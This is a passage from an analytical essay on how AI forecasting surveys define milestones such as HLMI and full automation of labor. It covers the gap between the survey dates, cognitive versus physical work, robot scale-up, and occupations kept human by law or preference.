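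FAOL requires every occupation to be automatable, so a single one that is hard to automate could delay it by decades. That does not explain why respondents to the 2023 survey also gave a later date for the occupation "AI researcher" than for HLMI. On the broad reading, AI research is one of the tasks that HLMI covers, so its date should have been no later. Respondents could not easily have overlooked this occupation, since it was their own.

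### Possible reasons for the gap

If the researchers read "task" narrowly, that would explain much of this. The survey's examples encourage a narrow reading because most are short and well specified, such as folding laundry or transcribing speech. The researchers gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Anyone who took "every task" to mean every task of that kind would expect HLMI fairly soon. They might overlook other parts of a job, such as an AI researcher having to choose a question worth several years of work.

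Another result in Grace and colleagues' paper supports the same conclusion. Researchers estimated how much of the progress toward human-level performance their own area of AI had made since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years until human level in the respondent's area, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. Reaching human level in a typical area should take less time than reaching it in every area, so the HLMI answers may describe typical tasks more than the hardest ones. Respondents even gave a later date for solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open problems in mathematics, than for HLMI. That isn't necessarily a contradiction, because human workers may be unable to solve the remaining problems too.

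In research on automation, the high-risk estimates in the previous section fell sharply once researchers accounted for the variety of tasks within occupations. These estimates cover different countries and do not forecast dates, but they suggest that jobs seem harder to automate when people consider the tasks involved. In the AI Impacts surveys, however, the question about tasks got earlier dates than the question about occupations. This makes it doubtful that respondents worked through everything that "every task" includes.

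The cost of joining tasks is a less convincing explanation for such a long gap. In the insurance example, if that cost fell by 5% a year and nothing else changed, machines would do the whole job for less than a human within six years. For the gap to last 69 years, joining the two tasks would have to cost more than $200 at first, even though a human does the whole job for $15. Work that the narrow reading leaves out, such as choosing research questions, could cause a longer delay because machines might be unable to do it at any price.

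Some respondents may have forecast adoption when asked about FAOL. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which machines do all the work, and people could have skimmed past the instruction to think about feasibility. If so, the two dates are consistent, because adoption can come long after feasibility. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, found it hard to believe that researchers expect AI to be able to do everything better than people and then remain partly unused for generations, and he suspected that they had not thought very hard about it. The dates for individual occupations also count against this explanation. Respondents expected truck drivers and retail salespeople to become fully automatable by the late 2030s, which would be fast if they meant actual replacement. The explanation fits AI research particularly poorly, because the companies that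 could build an automated AI researcher have every reason to use it at once.

The condition about disruption applies only to HLMI. It could in principle reverse the order, but it can explain a gap this large only if respondents were extremely pessimistic. Suppose someone reads "task" broadly and holds the median views about the next 20 years, a 30% chance of HLMI if science is not disrupted and a 2% chance of FAOL. Her chance of undisrupted science multiplied by 30% can be at most 2%, so she must think a major disruption within 20 years is at least 93% likely. With the mean answers, 34.7% and 12.3%, the minimum is still about 65%. Respondents gave an AI-caused catastrophe within a century a mean chance of only 14.4%. Other disasters could also disrupt science, but it is unlikely that most researchers expect one so soon. Respondents who answered the FAOL question may not have noticed that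 it lacked the condition, since they never saw the HLMI question.

The questions that came before FAOL probably affected the answers. Respondents first estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would become fully automatable. They then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become so, and dated it too. After doing this, they would know that FAOL cannot come before the date they gave for that occupation. Respondents did no similar exercise about the last task before answering the HLMI question.

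For example, suppose someone thinks that each of ten hard tasks has a 90% chance of being feasible by 2047, independently of the others. She may answer 90% if she thinks about a typical task, but the chance that all ten are feasible is 35%. The HLMI and FAOL questions both use "every" or "all", but only the FAOL questions prompted people to think about the hardest case. This could explain why even people who understood both definitions gave FAOL a later date. It does not explain why respondents dated AI researcher later than HLMI, because they dated that occupation before they had to think of the last one to be automated.

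Grace and colleagues do not claim to know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ. They write that if the two are the same event, the gap would seem to be a framing effect, meaning that how the question was asked changed the answers. They also allow that participants may see the two as less closely connected, or that the disruption condition and the preceding questions may have affected the answers. Portfolio reports similar uncertainty about the 2024 gap.

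"Framing effect" covers several of these explanations. A narrow reading of "task" and attention to the hardest case predict different results, so AI Impacts could test them by telling some HLMI respondents that an occupation counts as a task and asking others to name the last task that machines will master. Asking the same people about both milestones would show whether they consider the order a mistake once they see it. For now, the gap is good evidence that respondents did not treat "every task" as including every occupation, but weak evidence about what they took "task" to mean.

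### One date or two

Most reports on the surveys mention only HLMI. Grace left FAOL out of the headline figure in her 2022 report, and called the omission biased because FAOL was conceptually similar and had prompted much later estimates in 2016. Adamczewski found that the 2023 results for HLMI had been reported far more widely than those for FAOL, although the paper gives them equal prominence. The forecast date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

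Adamczewski pools the results for tasks and occupations into a single forecast, which gives the automation of "all tasks or occupations" a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073, and an 80% chance by 2103. He argues that separate results make the survey harder to summarize and leave room for selective interpretation, but he is only moderately confident that merging them is an improvement.

Merging the HLMI and FAOL answers is reasonable if both questions are about the same event and each biases the answers in a different direction. AI Impacts combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats for a similar reason. But those formats use the same definition, whereas HLMI and FAOL are defined separately and, on the narrow reading, are different events.

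Adamczewski's analysis suggests that respondents saw HLMI and FAOL differently. For the years 2080 and 2100, the FAOL forecasts split into two large groups, one with probabilities near zero and the other near 100%. The HLMI forecasts vary widely but don't split this way. About 15% of FAOL respondents in the fixed-probabilities format expected a 50% chance within 20 years, the median answer for HLMI. Perhaps some people read FAOL much as others read HLMI, while a second group thought of occupations that machines might never master. When Adamczewski averages the curves as the original survey did, the 80% date is 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL, because the skeptical group keeps the average low for centuries. Merging the questions hides this disagreement, so it seems better to report both dates with their definitions.

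Sarma and colleagues present the gap as a framing effect of more than 69 years, but they describe HLMI using Müller and Bostrom's definition, which covers only "most" professions and which AI Impacts did not use. Under that definition, the gap would not be puzzling, because machines could easily master most professions decades before they mastered the last one.

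## Thinking work and physical work

A machine that can do every task can do every cognitive task, which in this literature usually means every non-physical task. HLMI therefore entails the same milestone limited to cognitive work, provided that the human standard and the cost clause stay the same.

Reaching a milestone limited to cognitive work does not imply reaching HLMI, which also includes physical work. For example, AI might be able to do everything that lawyers, programmers and accountants do at their desks, while no machine can change the sheets under a hospital patient. The cognitive milestone could then have been reached, but HLMI could not.

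If every task is either cognitive or physical, "every task" arrives when the slower half does:

T(all) = max(T(cognitive), T(physical)).

If a forecaster gives AI a 60% chance of being able to do all thinking work by 2040 and a 30% chance of being able to do all physical work by then, she can give "every task" at most 30%, because it requires both. Her probability would be exactly 30% if she thinks AI will master physical work only after it can do all thinking work, and 18% if she considers the two independent.

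### Definitions that leave out physical work

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May 2026 about AGI, which it defined without physical work:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Range | "every primarily non-physical occupation", "across all sectors" |
| Share | "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they perform" |
| Human standard | Outperforms "the 90th percentile professional human employee", "based on 2025 performance" |
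| Cost | Running the system costs "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor" |
| Availability | "commercially available" |

HLMI covers far more work than the Institute's definition of AGI and has a stricter cost requirement, but it does not entail AGI in the Institute's sense. The Institute requires a single system that somebody sells, whereas thousands of specialized machines that nobody sells could meet the definition of HLMI.

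The experts' median date for this definition is 2050, conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. On the same condition, the experts give it a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expects it by 2047. Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts researchers put HLMI at 2042, so their date for the cognitive half alone should be 2042 or earlier. The experts' date may be later partly because it includes the wait for a commercial product and for the panel's agreement. The experts and the researchers may also disagree about AI.

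A footnote in the Institute's article defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms the top human on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Neither definition entails the other. A system that beats 95% of accountants but not the best one could meet the earlier definition but not the footnote's. The reverse could be true of a system that beats the best people at nearly all non-physical tasks but is very bad at everything translators do.

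The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. The Institute's AGI does not strictly require this milestone, although it sounds harder because it covers every non-physical occupation. An AI that does 90% of the tasks in every such occupation might be unable to do any of the jobs from start to finish. Sarma and colleagues describe a stricter milestone, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which must match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

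The Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) argues that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. It notes that robots seem to lag behind other AI. It also allows that an AI may need experience in a body to learn enough about the world for some cognitive tasks. If so, the cognitive milestone would require some physical ability, though far less than "every physical task".

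*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by mental abilities instead of jobs. It excludes motor skills and touch in order to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors", as quoted in a prediction-market question, *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* (2025). It also excludes specialized professional know-how. An AI could therefore reason and remember as well as an educated adult but be unable to do a tax lawyer's work. Such an AI would not meet the Institute's definition.

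*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that leaving out physical tasks is a value judgment about which tasks matter, and that physical tasks are no harder to turn into a test. Some tests do include them. For example, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should walk into an average American home and make coffee, which requires a body. *Physical AI* (2026) proposes "physical AGI", a system that acts reliably in the physical world and solves unfamiliar problems across many domains about as well as capable humans. A system could meet this definition without meeting the cognitive milestones, because it could handle the work in any kitchen or on any building site without knowing anything about company law.

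### Sorting tasks and sorting occupations

A forecaster can separate thinking work from physical work by sorting either tasks or whole occupations. Here is an imaginary economy with three workers:

| Occupation | Non-physical hours a week | Physical hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 36 | 4 |
| Surgeon | 22 | 18 |
| Electrician | 10 | 30 |

"All non-physical tasks" covers 68 hours, including the electrician's quotes and circuit plans. "All primarily non-physical occupations" covers 80 hours, because it includes the whole jobs of the auditor and the surgeon, even the hours the auditor spends counting stock and the surgeon spends operating. Neither milestone entails the other. An AI without a body could meet the first but not the second, and machines that replace the auditor and the surgeon might be unable to plan a circuit.

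The Forecasting Research Institute applies both filters, so its definition covers only the non-physical tasks in primarily non-physical occupations, which here take up 58 hours. Both of the broader milestones would require machines to do all of this work, but doing it would not be enough to meet either one.

The surgeon example shows that the classification of an occupation can change which of its tasks an AGI must be able to do. With the hours in the table, the Institute's AGI must be able to diagnose the surgeon's patients but need not operate on them. If she moved five hours a week from the clinic to the operating room, surgery would become a primarily physical occupation, and the definition would no longer require the diagnosis either. The AI Impacts survey, by contrast, treated "surgeon" as an occupation to automate as a whole, so the machines must do both.

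Some of her work is also hard to divide into thinking and physical work. She may find a problem by pressing on a patient's abdomen, or decide where to cut next from how the tissue feels. These decisions are cognitive, but she gets the information for them through her hands. An AI that diagnoses well from scans and written notes might lack what it needs to make them.

The auditor's job is almost all thinking, but she also has to visit warehouses and count what is there. A milestone that requires machines to do her whole job covers the counting, but the Institute's definition does not. If every knowledge job had one such physical duty, AI could do every cognitive task and still be unable to do any of those jobs in full. The phrase "intelligent enough" in Astral Codex Ten's definition suggests that lacking hands would not disqualify an AI.

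### What "unaided" excludes

The AI Impacts definitions of HLMI and FAOL both refer to "unaided machines". Suppose an AI watches through an apprentice electrician's helmet camera and tells her through an earpiece which wire to connect next. Together they may wire a house better and more cheaply than an experienced electrician, but a human does the physical work, so the machine is not unaided and this does not count toward HLMI. Without the word "unaided", cognitive AI might satisfy much of the "every task" requirement by directing people to do the physical work.

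Physical production could still grow enormously before HLMI is achieved. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect a stage in which AI directs human manual workers before robots replace them. They guess that better instructions would double each worker's output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers switching to manual jobs would double total output again. Multiplied and rounded, these factors give about ten times today's physical output. They call their paper a rough research note, and each factor is uncertain.

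"Unaided" presumably means that no human does any part of the task itself, though humans may still support it indirectly, for example by running power stations. Some cases are borderline, such as a cleaning robot that gets stuck twice a day and needs someone to free it.

When a surgeon operates through a robot from another room, the human does the thinking and the machine does the physical work, which is the reverse of the earpiece case. This system is not unaided either. If an AI in a distant data center controls the same robot, the system counts as unaided because every part of it is a machine.

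Remote jobs also include some physical work. Someone who steers an underwater robot from a desk has a remote job, so an AI that can do every remote job can do that work too. The more physical jobs people can do by remote control, the closer "every remote job" comes to meaning "every job".

### Would thinking machines bring capable robots?

Many writers expect cognitive AI to lead to physical automation. According to one definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), human-level AI "would necessarily imply" that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. If "human-level" covers only thinking, this is true only if most paid tasks are cognitive or cognitive AI also leads to robots that can do physical work.

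Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, states this assumption openly. He defines AGI by cognitive tasks, then assumes that AGI-powered robots will be able to do any physical work "soon after AGI is reached". His model gives output as

Y = A F(K, L + M),

where A is technology, K is capital, L is human labor and M is machines. Adding M to L treats machines as perfect substitutes for workers in every job. His definition of AGI justifies this for thinking work, but for physical work he needs the assumption about robots. In a footnote he adds that robots able to do any human task will probably take more than five years, and that AGI will probably design them if humans have not done so first.

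The argument from designing robots to doing "every task" needs at least five premises:

- Design: AI that can do all cognitive work can design machines for every physical task, along with the software to control them.
- Manufacturing: factories can build these machines.
- Materials: there are enough parts and raw materials.
- Time: all of this happens by the date in question.
- Cost: the finished machines do each task more cheaply than a human worker.

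None of these follows from the meaning of "all cognitive tasks". Together they form a causal bridging assumption, because the AI has to bring about the robots. A forecaster who is sure that the AI will eventually do so may still expect a long delay.

The design premise does not follow from the definition, even though robot engineering is mostly cognitive work. The definition guarantees only that AI is at least as good as human engineers at the required standard, and human engineers have not yet built a robot that can do every physical task. Millions of fast AI engineers would probably succeed sooner, but they would still need to test prototypes. Davidson and Hadshar point out that data on physical tasks is expensive to gather, whereas office work leaves plenty of documents and recordings.

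Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues more directly that an AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. The argument is weakest on real-time control, since an animator can spend an hour on one second of movement, but a robot that has dropped a glass has a fraction of a second to catch it.

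Binder has better evidence that the hardware is good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Simple hands are enough for at least these kinds of work when a capable mind controls them.

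Manufacturing, materials and time matter most for milestones that require robots to be in use. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, studied past surges in production, factory construction and supplies of parts. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Existing suppliers make enough precision reducers, the gears that trade a motor's speed for force at a joint, for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think that output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume that humans run the expansion, so AI managers might expand production faster. HLMI requires only that machines can do the work, so a shortage of gears would delay it much less, unless the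 shortage kept robots too expensive.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. On a 40-hour week it would take 25 weeks. Both figures leave out repairs and the computing needed to control the robot, which may not be cheap.

A forecaster who accepts the premises with some delay has to keep her dates within limits. For any delay of d years,

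P(cognitive by t) ≤ P(all by t + d) + P(robots take more than d years longer).

If a forecaster gives "all cognitive tasks" a 50% chance by 2035 and sees a 20% chance that robots will take more than ten years longer to do physical tasks, she must give "all tasks" at least a 30% chance by 2045.

### If some physical work is never automated

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, examines what would happen if the bridging assumption failed. Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing, moving and handling objects, which people find easy, often take far more computation than logic and mathematics. Bara adds this to an economic model by Restrepo in which computers eventually take over all essential work and labor's share of income falls to zero. In Bara's version, output depends on both cognitive work C and physical work P:

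Y = A C^(1−β) P^β.

If computers can do all cognitive work (C) but can never do some essential part of physical work (P), then more computing power raises C without limit, while P still depends on the number of human workers. Workers therefore permanently keep a share β of income. In this case, AI reaches the "all cognitive tasks" milestone but never reaches "all tasks."

Bara also works out a case in which physical work is merely expensive to automate. Replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work, and the supply of computing grows by about 22% a year. Machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. If r is the ratio of the two computing costs and g is the growth rate, the gap is

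ln(r)/g = ln(10,000,000)/0.2 ≈ 81 years.

The result is very sensitive to both numbers. The estimates that Bara cites for reasoning and for robot control imply a ratio anywhere from a hundred to ten million, and his example uses the top of that range. The gap would shrink to 23 years if the ratio were a hundred, or if the ratio stayed the same but computing power doubled every year. With both changes, it would be less than seven years. The model shows that a finite difference in required computing power can separate the two milestones by decades, but it gives little reason to expect 81 years.

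The claim that machines will never be able to do some physical work is harder to defend. Bara appeals to physical limits, such as those on energy or reaction time, but Davidson and Hadshar note that human bodies prove human-level physical ability is possible. A permanent gap would more plausibly come from cost, or from people deciding not to build the machines.

Binder considers an economy in which humans must still do one task in 20. Workers could move to that task from all the others, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. He concludes that a few such tasks would not prevent explosive growth. However, a milestone that requires AI to do "every task" is not met while even one of them remains.

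### How far robots trail

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI is much further along on computer-based work than on physical work. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a human would need. At an 80% success rate, that length was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on April 20, 2026. It rose to 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

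For robots, *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) uses a five-level scale modeled on the one for self-driving cars. A level 1 system helps with a few elementary tasks, and a level 5 system does open-ended tasks on its own. The review places the robots of 2025 between levels 1 and 2. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots that year, mostly for research or marketing, because most could not do much useful work. Binder reports that the newest systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

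These measurements do not share a common scale, so they cannot show how many years robots are behind. Researchers also did not always expect physical tasks to come last. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers expected AI to take 17 years to become able to wire a new home and 22 years to become able to prove theorems publishable in top journals. Binder reports that by August 2026, AI systems had begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems.

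Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have counted physical manipulation as part of occupations but not of tasks, which would help explain the late FAOL date. The respondents' examples provide little support for this explanation. The occupations they named as likely to be among the last automated were most often in computing or mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77).

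Some physical milestones may also come well before the broad cognitive ones. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* cites a Metaculus forecast of mid-2032 for a general household robot, 18 years before the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI. The two forecasts are compatible because a robot can clean and cook without being able to outperform most lawyers.

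## Jobs where people prefer or the law requires a human

A milestone that covers every occupation can go unmet because of one job. Suppose machines surpass people at every mental and physical skill, but the law still requires jurors to be human. If being human counts as part of the juror's job, no machine can do that job, and full automation of labor (FAOL) never occurs.

A long list of occupations makes such an obstacle likely. One US survey, described below, used a list of 940. If each occupation had a one-in-a-thousand chance of staying closed to machines forever, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would stay closed is 1 − 0.999^940, or about 61%. A forecaster who accepted these assumptions and took "all" literally could give FAOL at most a 39% chance of ever arriving. A milestone requiring only "90% of occupations" would be much more likely to be reached, because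 at least 95 of the 940 would have to stay closed to prevent it.

### Why a job might stay human

A statute can require jurors, sentencing judges and holders of medical licenses to be human. It remains in force when AI improves, though legislators may then decide to repeal it. If they passed it because humans were better at the job, a good enough machine removes that reason, but the law can still stay in force for decades.

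In other jobs, being human is part of the service. One of the 39 tasks in the AI Impacts survey is for a two-legged robot to beat people in a 5-kilometer city race. A robot that did this would not replace professional runners, because spectators come to see what a human body can do. Similarly, some believers hold that only a person can perform certain rites. A machine cannot qualify for these roles by performing better.

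Customers may also pay more for a human, for example in child care or live music. Whether a machine's performance could change their minds depends on why they prefer a human. A father who wants a human babysitter because he thinks a robot would not notice a choking child may change his mind when he sees the robot's safety record, but the record is irrelevant if his reason is that he thinks people should raise children.

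Finally, someone may have to be answerable for mistakes. Better AI makes mistakes rarer, but nobody can punish a machine for the ones it still makes. However, the answerable person need not do the work. One engineer could sign off on many bridges that machines designed, or the manufacturer could accept liability. The need for accountability is therefore better at protecting the jobs of a few people who sign off on work than those of a whole occupation. This need can also be hard to distinguish from dislike of AI. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) asked people to judge hiring and grading by AI "without human review", and someone who objects to either might accept it if a human checked the results.

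None of these reasons concerns ability, but some jobs that seem to stay human by preference may do so because machines are worse at them. Wong (2026) argues in *The Skill Content of AI* that AI learns from records, and that no record contains what it is like to live through a situation. For example, a doctor who has helped many patients through bad news knows things that are not in her notes. If Wong is right, people will keep some jobs because they do them better. But his model assumes that AI has no data of this kind and can never get any, so his conclusion that some work will stay human permanently follows largely from that assumption. He also cites an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve a problem that depended on interpreting an interview. The experiment tested a model from 2023, so it cannot establish a permanent limit.

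### Three readings of the exemption clause

AI Impacts anticipated the juror problem and used it as the example in its exemption clause, which tells respondents to ignore aspects of work in which being human is intrinsically an advantage. Respondents could have applied this clause in three ways:

- Ignore the human aspect, and ask whether machines can do the rest of the job.
- Drop the job from the list of occupations.
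- Count the job as already automated.

Here is what each reading would require for three jobs:

| | Juror | Therapist | Footballer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human aspect | The court accepts only humans | Many clients want to confide in a human | Fans want to watch humans compete |
| Ignore the aspect | Machines must weigh evidence and deliberate better | Machines must diagnose and treat better | Machines must play better, or nothing is left to judge |
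| Drop the job | No requirement | No requirement, if the human aspect is large enough | No requirement |
| Count it as automated | No requirement | No requirement, if the human aspect is large enough | No requirement |

The juror is the easiest case. Whether or not a machine would be accepted as a juror, it could be good or bad at following testimony, noticing contradictions and arguing with eleven other people, all of which the job requires.

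It is unclear how much respondents should ignore in the therapist's case. Clients may trust a human more, but winning their trust is also a large part of a therapist's skill. If respondents ignore the whole relationship, a machine could pass by giving clients excellent advice even if they all quit early. If respondents ignore only the dislike of machines as such, the machine must still be able to keep its clients. Dropping the job instead requires a cut-off, because some customers prefer a human in almost any job that involves meeting people, and dropping every such job may leave a short list.

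For some jobs, such as footballer, ignoring the human aspect may leave nothing to assess. One respondent might say that the rest of the footballer's job is to run, pass and score, which a robot could do better. Another might say that the job is to take part in a human contest, so ignoring the human aspect amounts to dropping the occupation.

For a milestone that covers all jobs, such as FAOL, excluding a job has the same effect as counting it as automated, because either way the milestone arrives when machines can do every other job. It is stricter to ignore only the parts of a job where being human is an advantage, because machines must still do the rest of the juror's and the therapist's work. A definition with no exemption is stricter still, because a machine that beats human jurors despite the disadvantage of not being human also beats them when we ignore that disadvantage.

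The wording favors the first reading because it refers to "aspects of occupations" rather than occupations. The exemption in Zhang and colleagues' survey covers whole tasks, which is closer to dropping the job.

### When "every task" still requires "every occupation"

The "every task" milestone, HLMI, has a matching exemption. HLMI therefore still entails FAOL on the broad reading of "task", as long as the respondent reads both exemptions the same way. The table shows what happens when the respondent reads them differently.

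| Exemption in HLMI | FAOL ignores the human aspect | FAOL drops the job or counts it | FAOL has no exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the human aspect | Entailed | Entailed | Not entailed |
| Drops the task or counts it | Not entailed | Entailed | Not entailed |
| None | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed |

The therapist is a counterexample for the first cell in the middle row. Suppose someone drops therapy from the list of tasks because clients want a human, and machines master every remaining task but still choose treatments poorly. HLMI has arrived, but FAOL has not if its definition excludes only the clients' preference and still requires machines to do the rest of a therapist's job well.

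Jury service shows why the two implications in the last column fail. Machines could weigh evidence better than any human, which would satisfy HLMI with an exemption, even if courts still did not allow them to serve as jurors.

The difference can be large in a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives HLMI, with its exemption, a 90% chance by 2100, but puts the chance that no job will still be reserved for humans by then at only 20%. She can give FAOL at most 20% if it has no exemption, but must give it at least 90% if the exemptions match and she uses the broad reading.

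### Whether a law or a taste is "intrinsic"

AI Impacts must be using "intrinsic advantage" to mean an advantage that people have because they are human and not because of any skill. The survey's own example is being accepted on a jury, which depends on a legal rule that a country could change to admit machines. In a stricter sense, an intrinsic advantage would exist in any society, and neither legal requirements nor preferences for humans seem to qualify, because laws change and tastes vary.

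To apply this weaker meaning, one can ask whether the human would keep the advantage over a machine that did the same work equally well. The juror would, because the court requires a human regardless of performance. A therapist would too if the client wants a human listener for its own sake, but not if the client merely expects a machine to give worse advice. That expectation concerns performance, so it should stay in the assessment.

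On this meaning, even a law passed purely to protect incomes gives humans an "intrinsic" advantage. Suppose a legislature reserves every occupation for humans. If the exemption drops reserved jobs or counts them as automated, FAOL arrives the day the law passes, even if machines can do none of those jobs. If the exemption only removes the legal obstacle from the assessment, the law makes no difference to FAOL. That is a good reason to read the exemption as only removing the obstacle, which also fits the survey's instruction to think about feasibility instead of adoption.

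Respondents probably did not all adopt the same reading, but few seem to have regarded reserved jobs as a permanent barrier. Grace and colleagues recorded an answer of "never" as 100 million years. In the reanalysis for AI Impacts, the mean answer for a 90% chance of FAOL was about 1.01 million years. If the reanalysis used the same coding, at most about 1% of those answers can have been "never", because a larger share would have pushed the mean higher. Respondents most often named computing, mathematics and science as the fields likely to be automated last, and in those fields the law does not usually require a human, nor do people usually prefer one. Reserved jobs such as juror and priest therefore probably have little to do with the late date for FAOL.

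### Which jobs the public would keep

In their 2025 working paper *Performance or Principle*, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate objections to AI's performance from objections in principle. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, they surveyed 2,357 US adults on 940 occupations. Each participant rated a sample of occupations twice, first for AI as it is now and then for an imagined AI that does the job better and more cheaply than humans. Participants also answered questions about moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI in a job is wrong whatever the benefits.

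The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with the better, cheaper AI. About 12% remained off limits because people found their automation morally repugnant. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the paper's abstract, also lists the occupations at both ends of the repugnance scale, which runs from 1 to 7:

| Most repugnant to automate | Score | Least repugnant to automate | Score |
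|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

The top five include jobs where the law, the nature of the service or customers' taste might require a human. People were more ambivalent about roughly 30% of occupations, which fall between the 12% they found repugnant for AI to take over and the 58% they accepted. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article in a Shanghai University of Finance and Economics newsletter, gives nuclear reactor operators and bakers as examples of occupations that technical advances alone would not open to AI.

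Comparing current with better AI is the most useful part of the design, because it shows how much opposition disappears when respondents assume the machine performs well. But the scores for single occupations are imprecise. The 23,570 ratings amount to about ten per participant and 25 per occupation, so the order of clergy and childcare workers could easily be due to chance. Some respondents may also have been unable to imagine a machine that is better at therapy, and so were still objecting to its performance.

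A more serious limitation is that the survey measures what people approve of, not what they buy or what the law permits. A childless respondent can oppose robot nannies without ever having to pay for a human one, and a parent who opposes them might still hire one if a human nanny cost ten times as much. The 12% is therefore a rough guide to where preferences and laws might keep humans in work, and it does not measure whether machines could do these jobs.

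Workers' wishes are even further from what customers want. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduced WORKBank, a database built from the answers of 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations. Between January and May 2025, workers rated 844 tasks from their own jobs on a scale from 1 to 5, based on how much they would want an AI to do the task for them if it could do it completely. Before answering, they considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether they might lose their job.

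For 46.1% of the tasks, the average answer was above 3, which Shao and colleagues treat as a positive attitude. The average was 4 or more for only about 7% of tasks, and 2 or less for about 6%. In recorded interviews, 28% of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their daily work. Of these, 45% doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, 23% feared losing their jobs, and 16% (less than 5% of all participants) thought that AI lacked human qualities.

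The WORKBank database may show where workers would resist automation, but a worker's wish to keep a task has no bearing on FAOL because it does not make her better or cheaper than a machine. For example, an accountant who enjoys preparing tax returns gives her clients no reason to pay extra for a human. WORKBank also covers only tasks that people can do on a computer, so it leaves out much of the hands-on care where customers' preference for humans may be strongest.

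Shao and colleagues also asked how much collaboration between worker and AI each task would need. In 45.2% of the occupations, the most common answer was an equal partnership. The question was about what the task would need "effectively", so a worker could choose partnership either because she doubted the AI's ability or because she thought a human should take part. A better AI would remove the first reason but not the second.

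### Jobs kept for humans by preference

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) call a job "nostalgic" if employers hire humans for it merely because they are human, even though machines could do the work better and more cheaply. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. They discuss these jobs as an objection to the idea that human labor could become redundant, and argue that the objection rests on three assumptions.

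For these jobs, people must be able to tell humans from machines. Korinek and Juelfs imagine a robot priest that has more emotional intelligence than any human and makes occasional small mistakes to avoid detection. This problem seems manageable because a church could check its priests' identities, but it is more serious for remote work, such as therapy by text message.

People must also keep preferring humans when machines have an equal or better record. Korinek and Juelfs suggest that artificial judges might be more accurate and humane than human ones, without their bias and inconsistency, and that insisting on inferior human work might then seem "brutish". This is an argument that people should change their minds, but they may not. Friis and Riley's off-limits jobs are some evidence that people can still prefer humans when machines perform better, at least in survey answers.

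Finally, people must have enough income to pay for services performed by humans. Suppose people receive $20 trillion a year from all sources and spend 15% of it on services that they insist a human perform. That is $3 trillion, or $30,000 for each of 100 million workers. If machines' owners reinvest almost everything in more machines and people receive only $2 trillion, the same 15% provides $3,000 per worker, so the nostalgic jobs still exist but do not pay a living wage.

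Korinek and Juelfs define three conditions to make the connection between jobs and wages precise. Output is F(ℓ, m), where ℓ is human labor and m is machines, measured in units that cost 1 each. Keeping a worker alive costs c₀.

- Perfect substitutability: some quantity Δm of extra machines can always make up for removing all the workers, so that F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m).
- Strong redundancy: these extra machines also cost less than keeping the workers alive, so that Δm < c₀ℓ.
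- Weak redundancy: the competitive wage is below the cost of staying alive, so that F_ℓ(ℓ, m) < c₀, where F_ℓ is the extra output from one more unit of labor.

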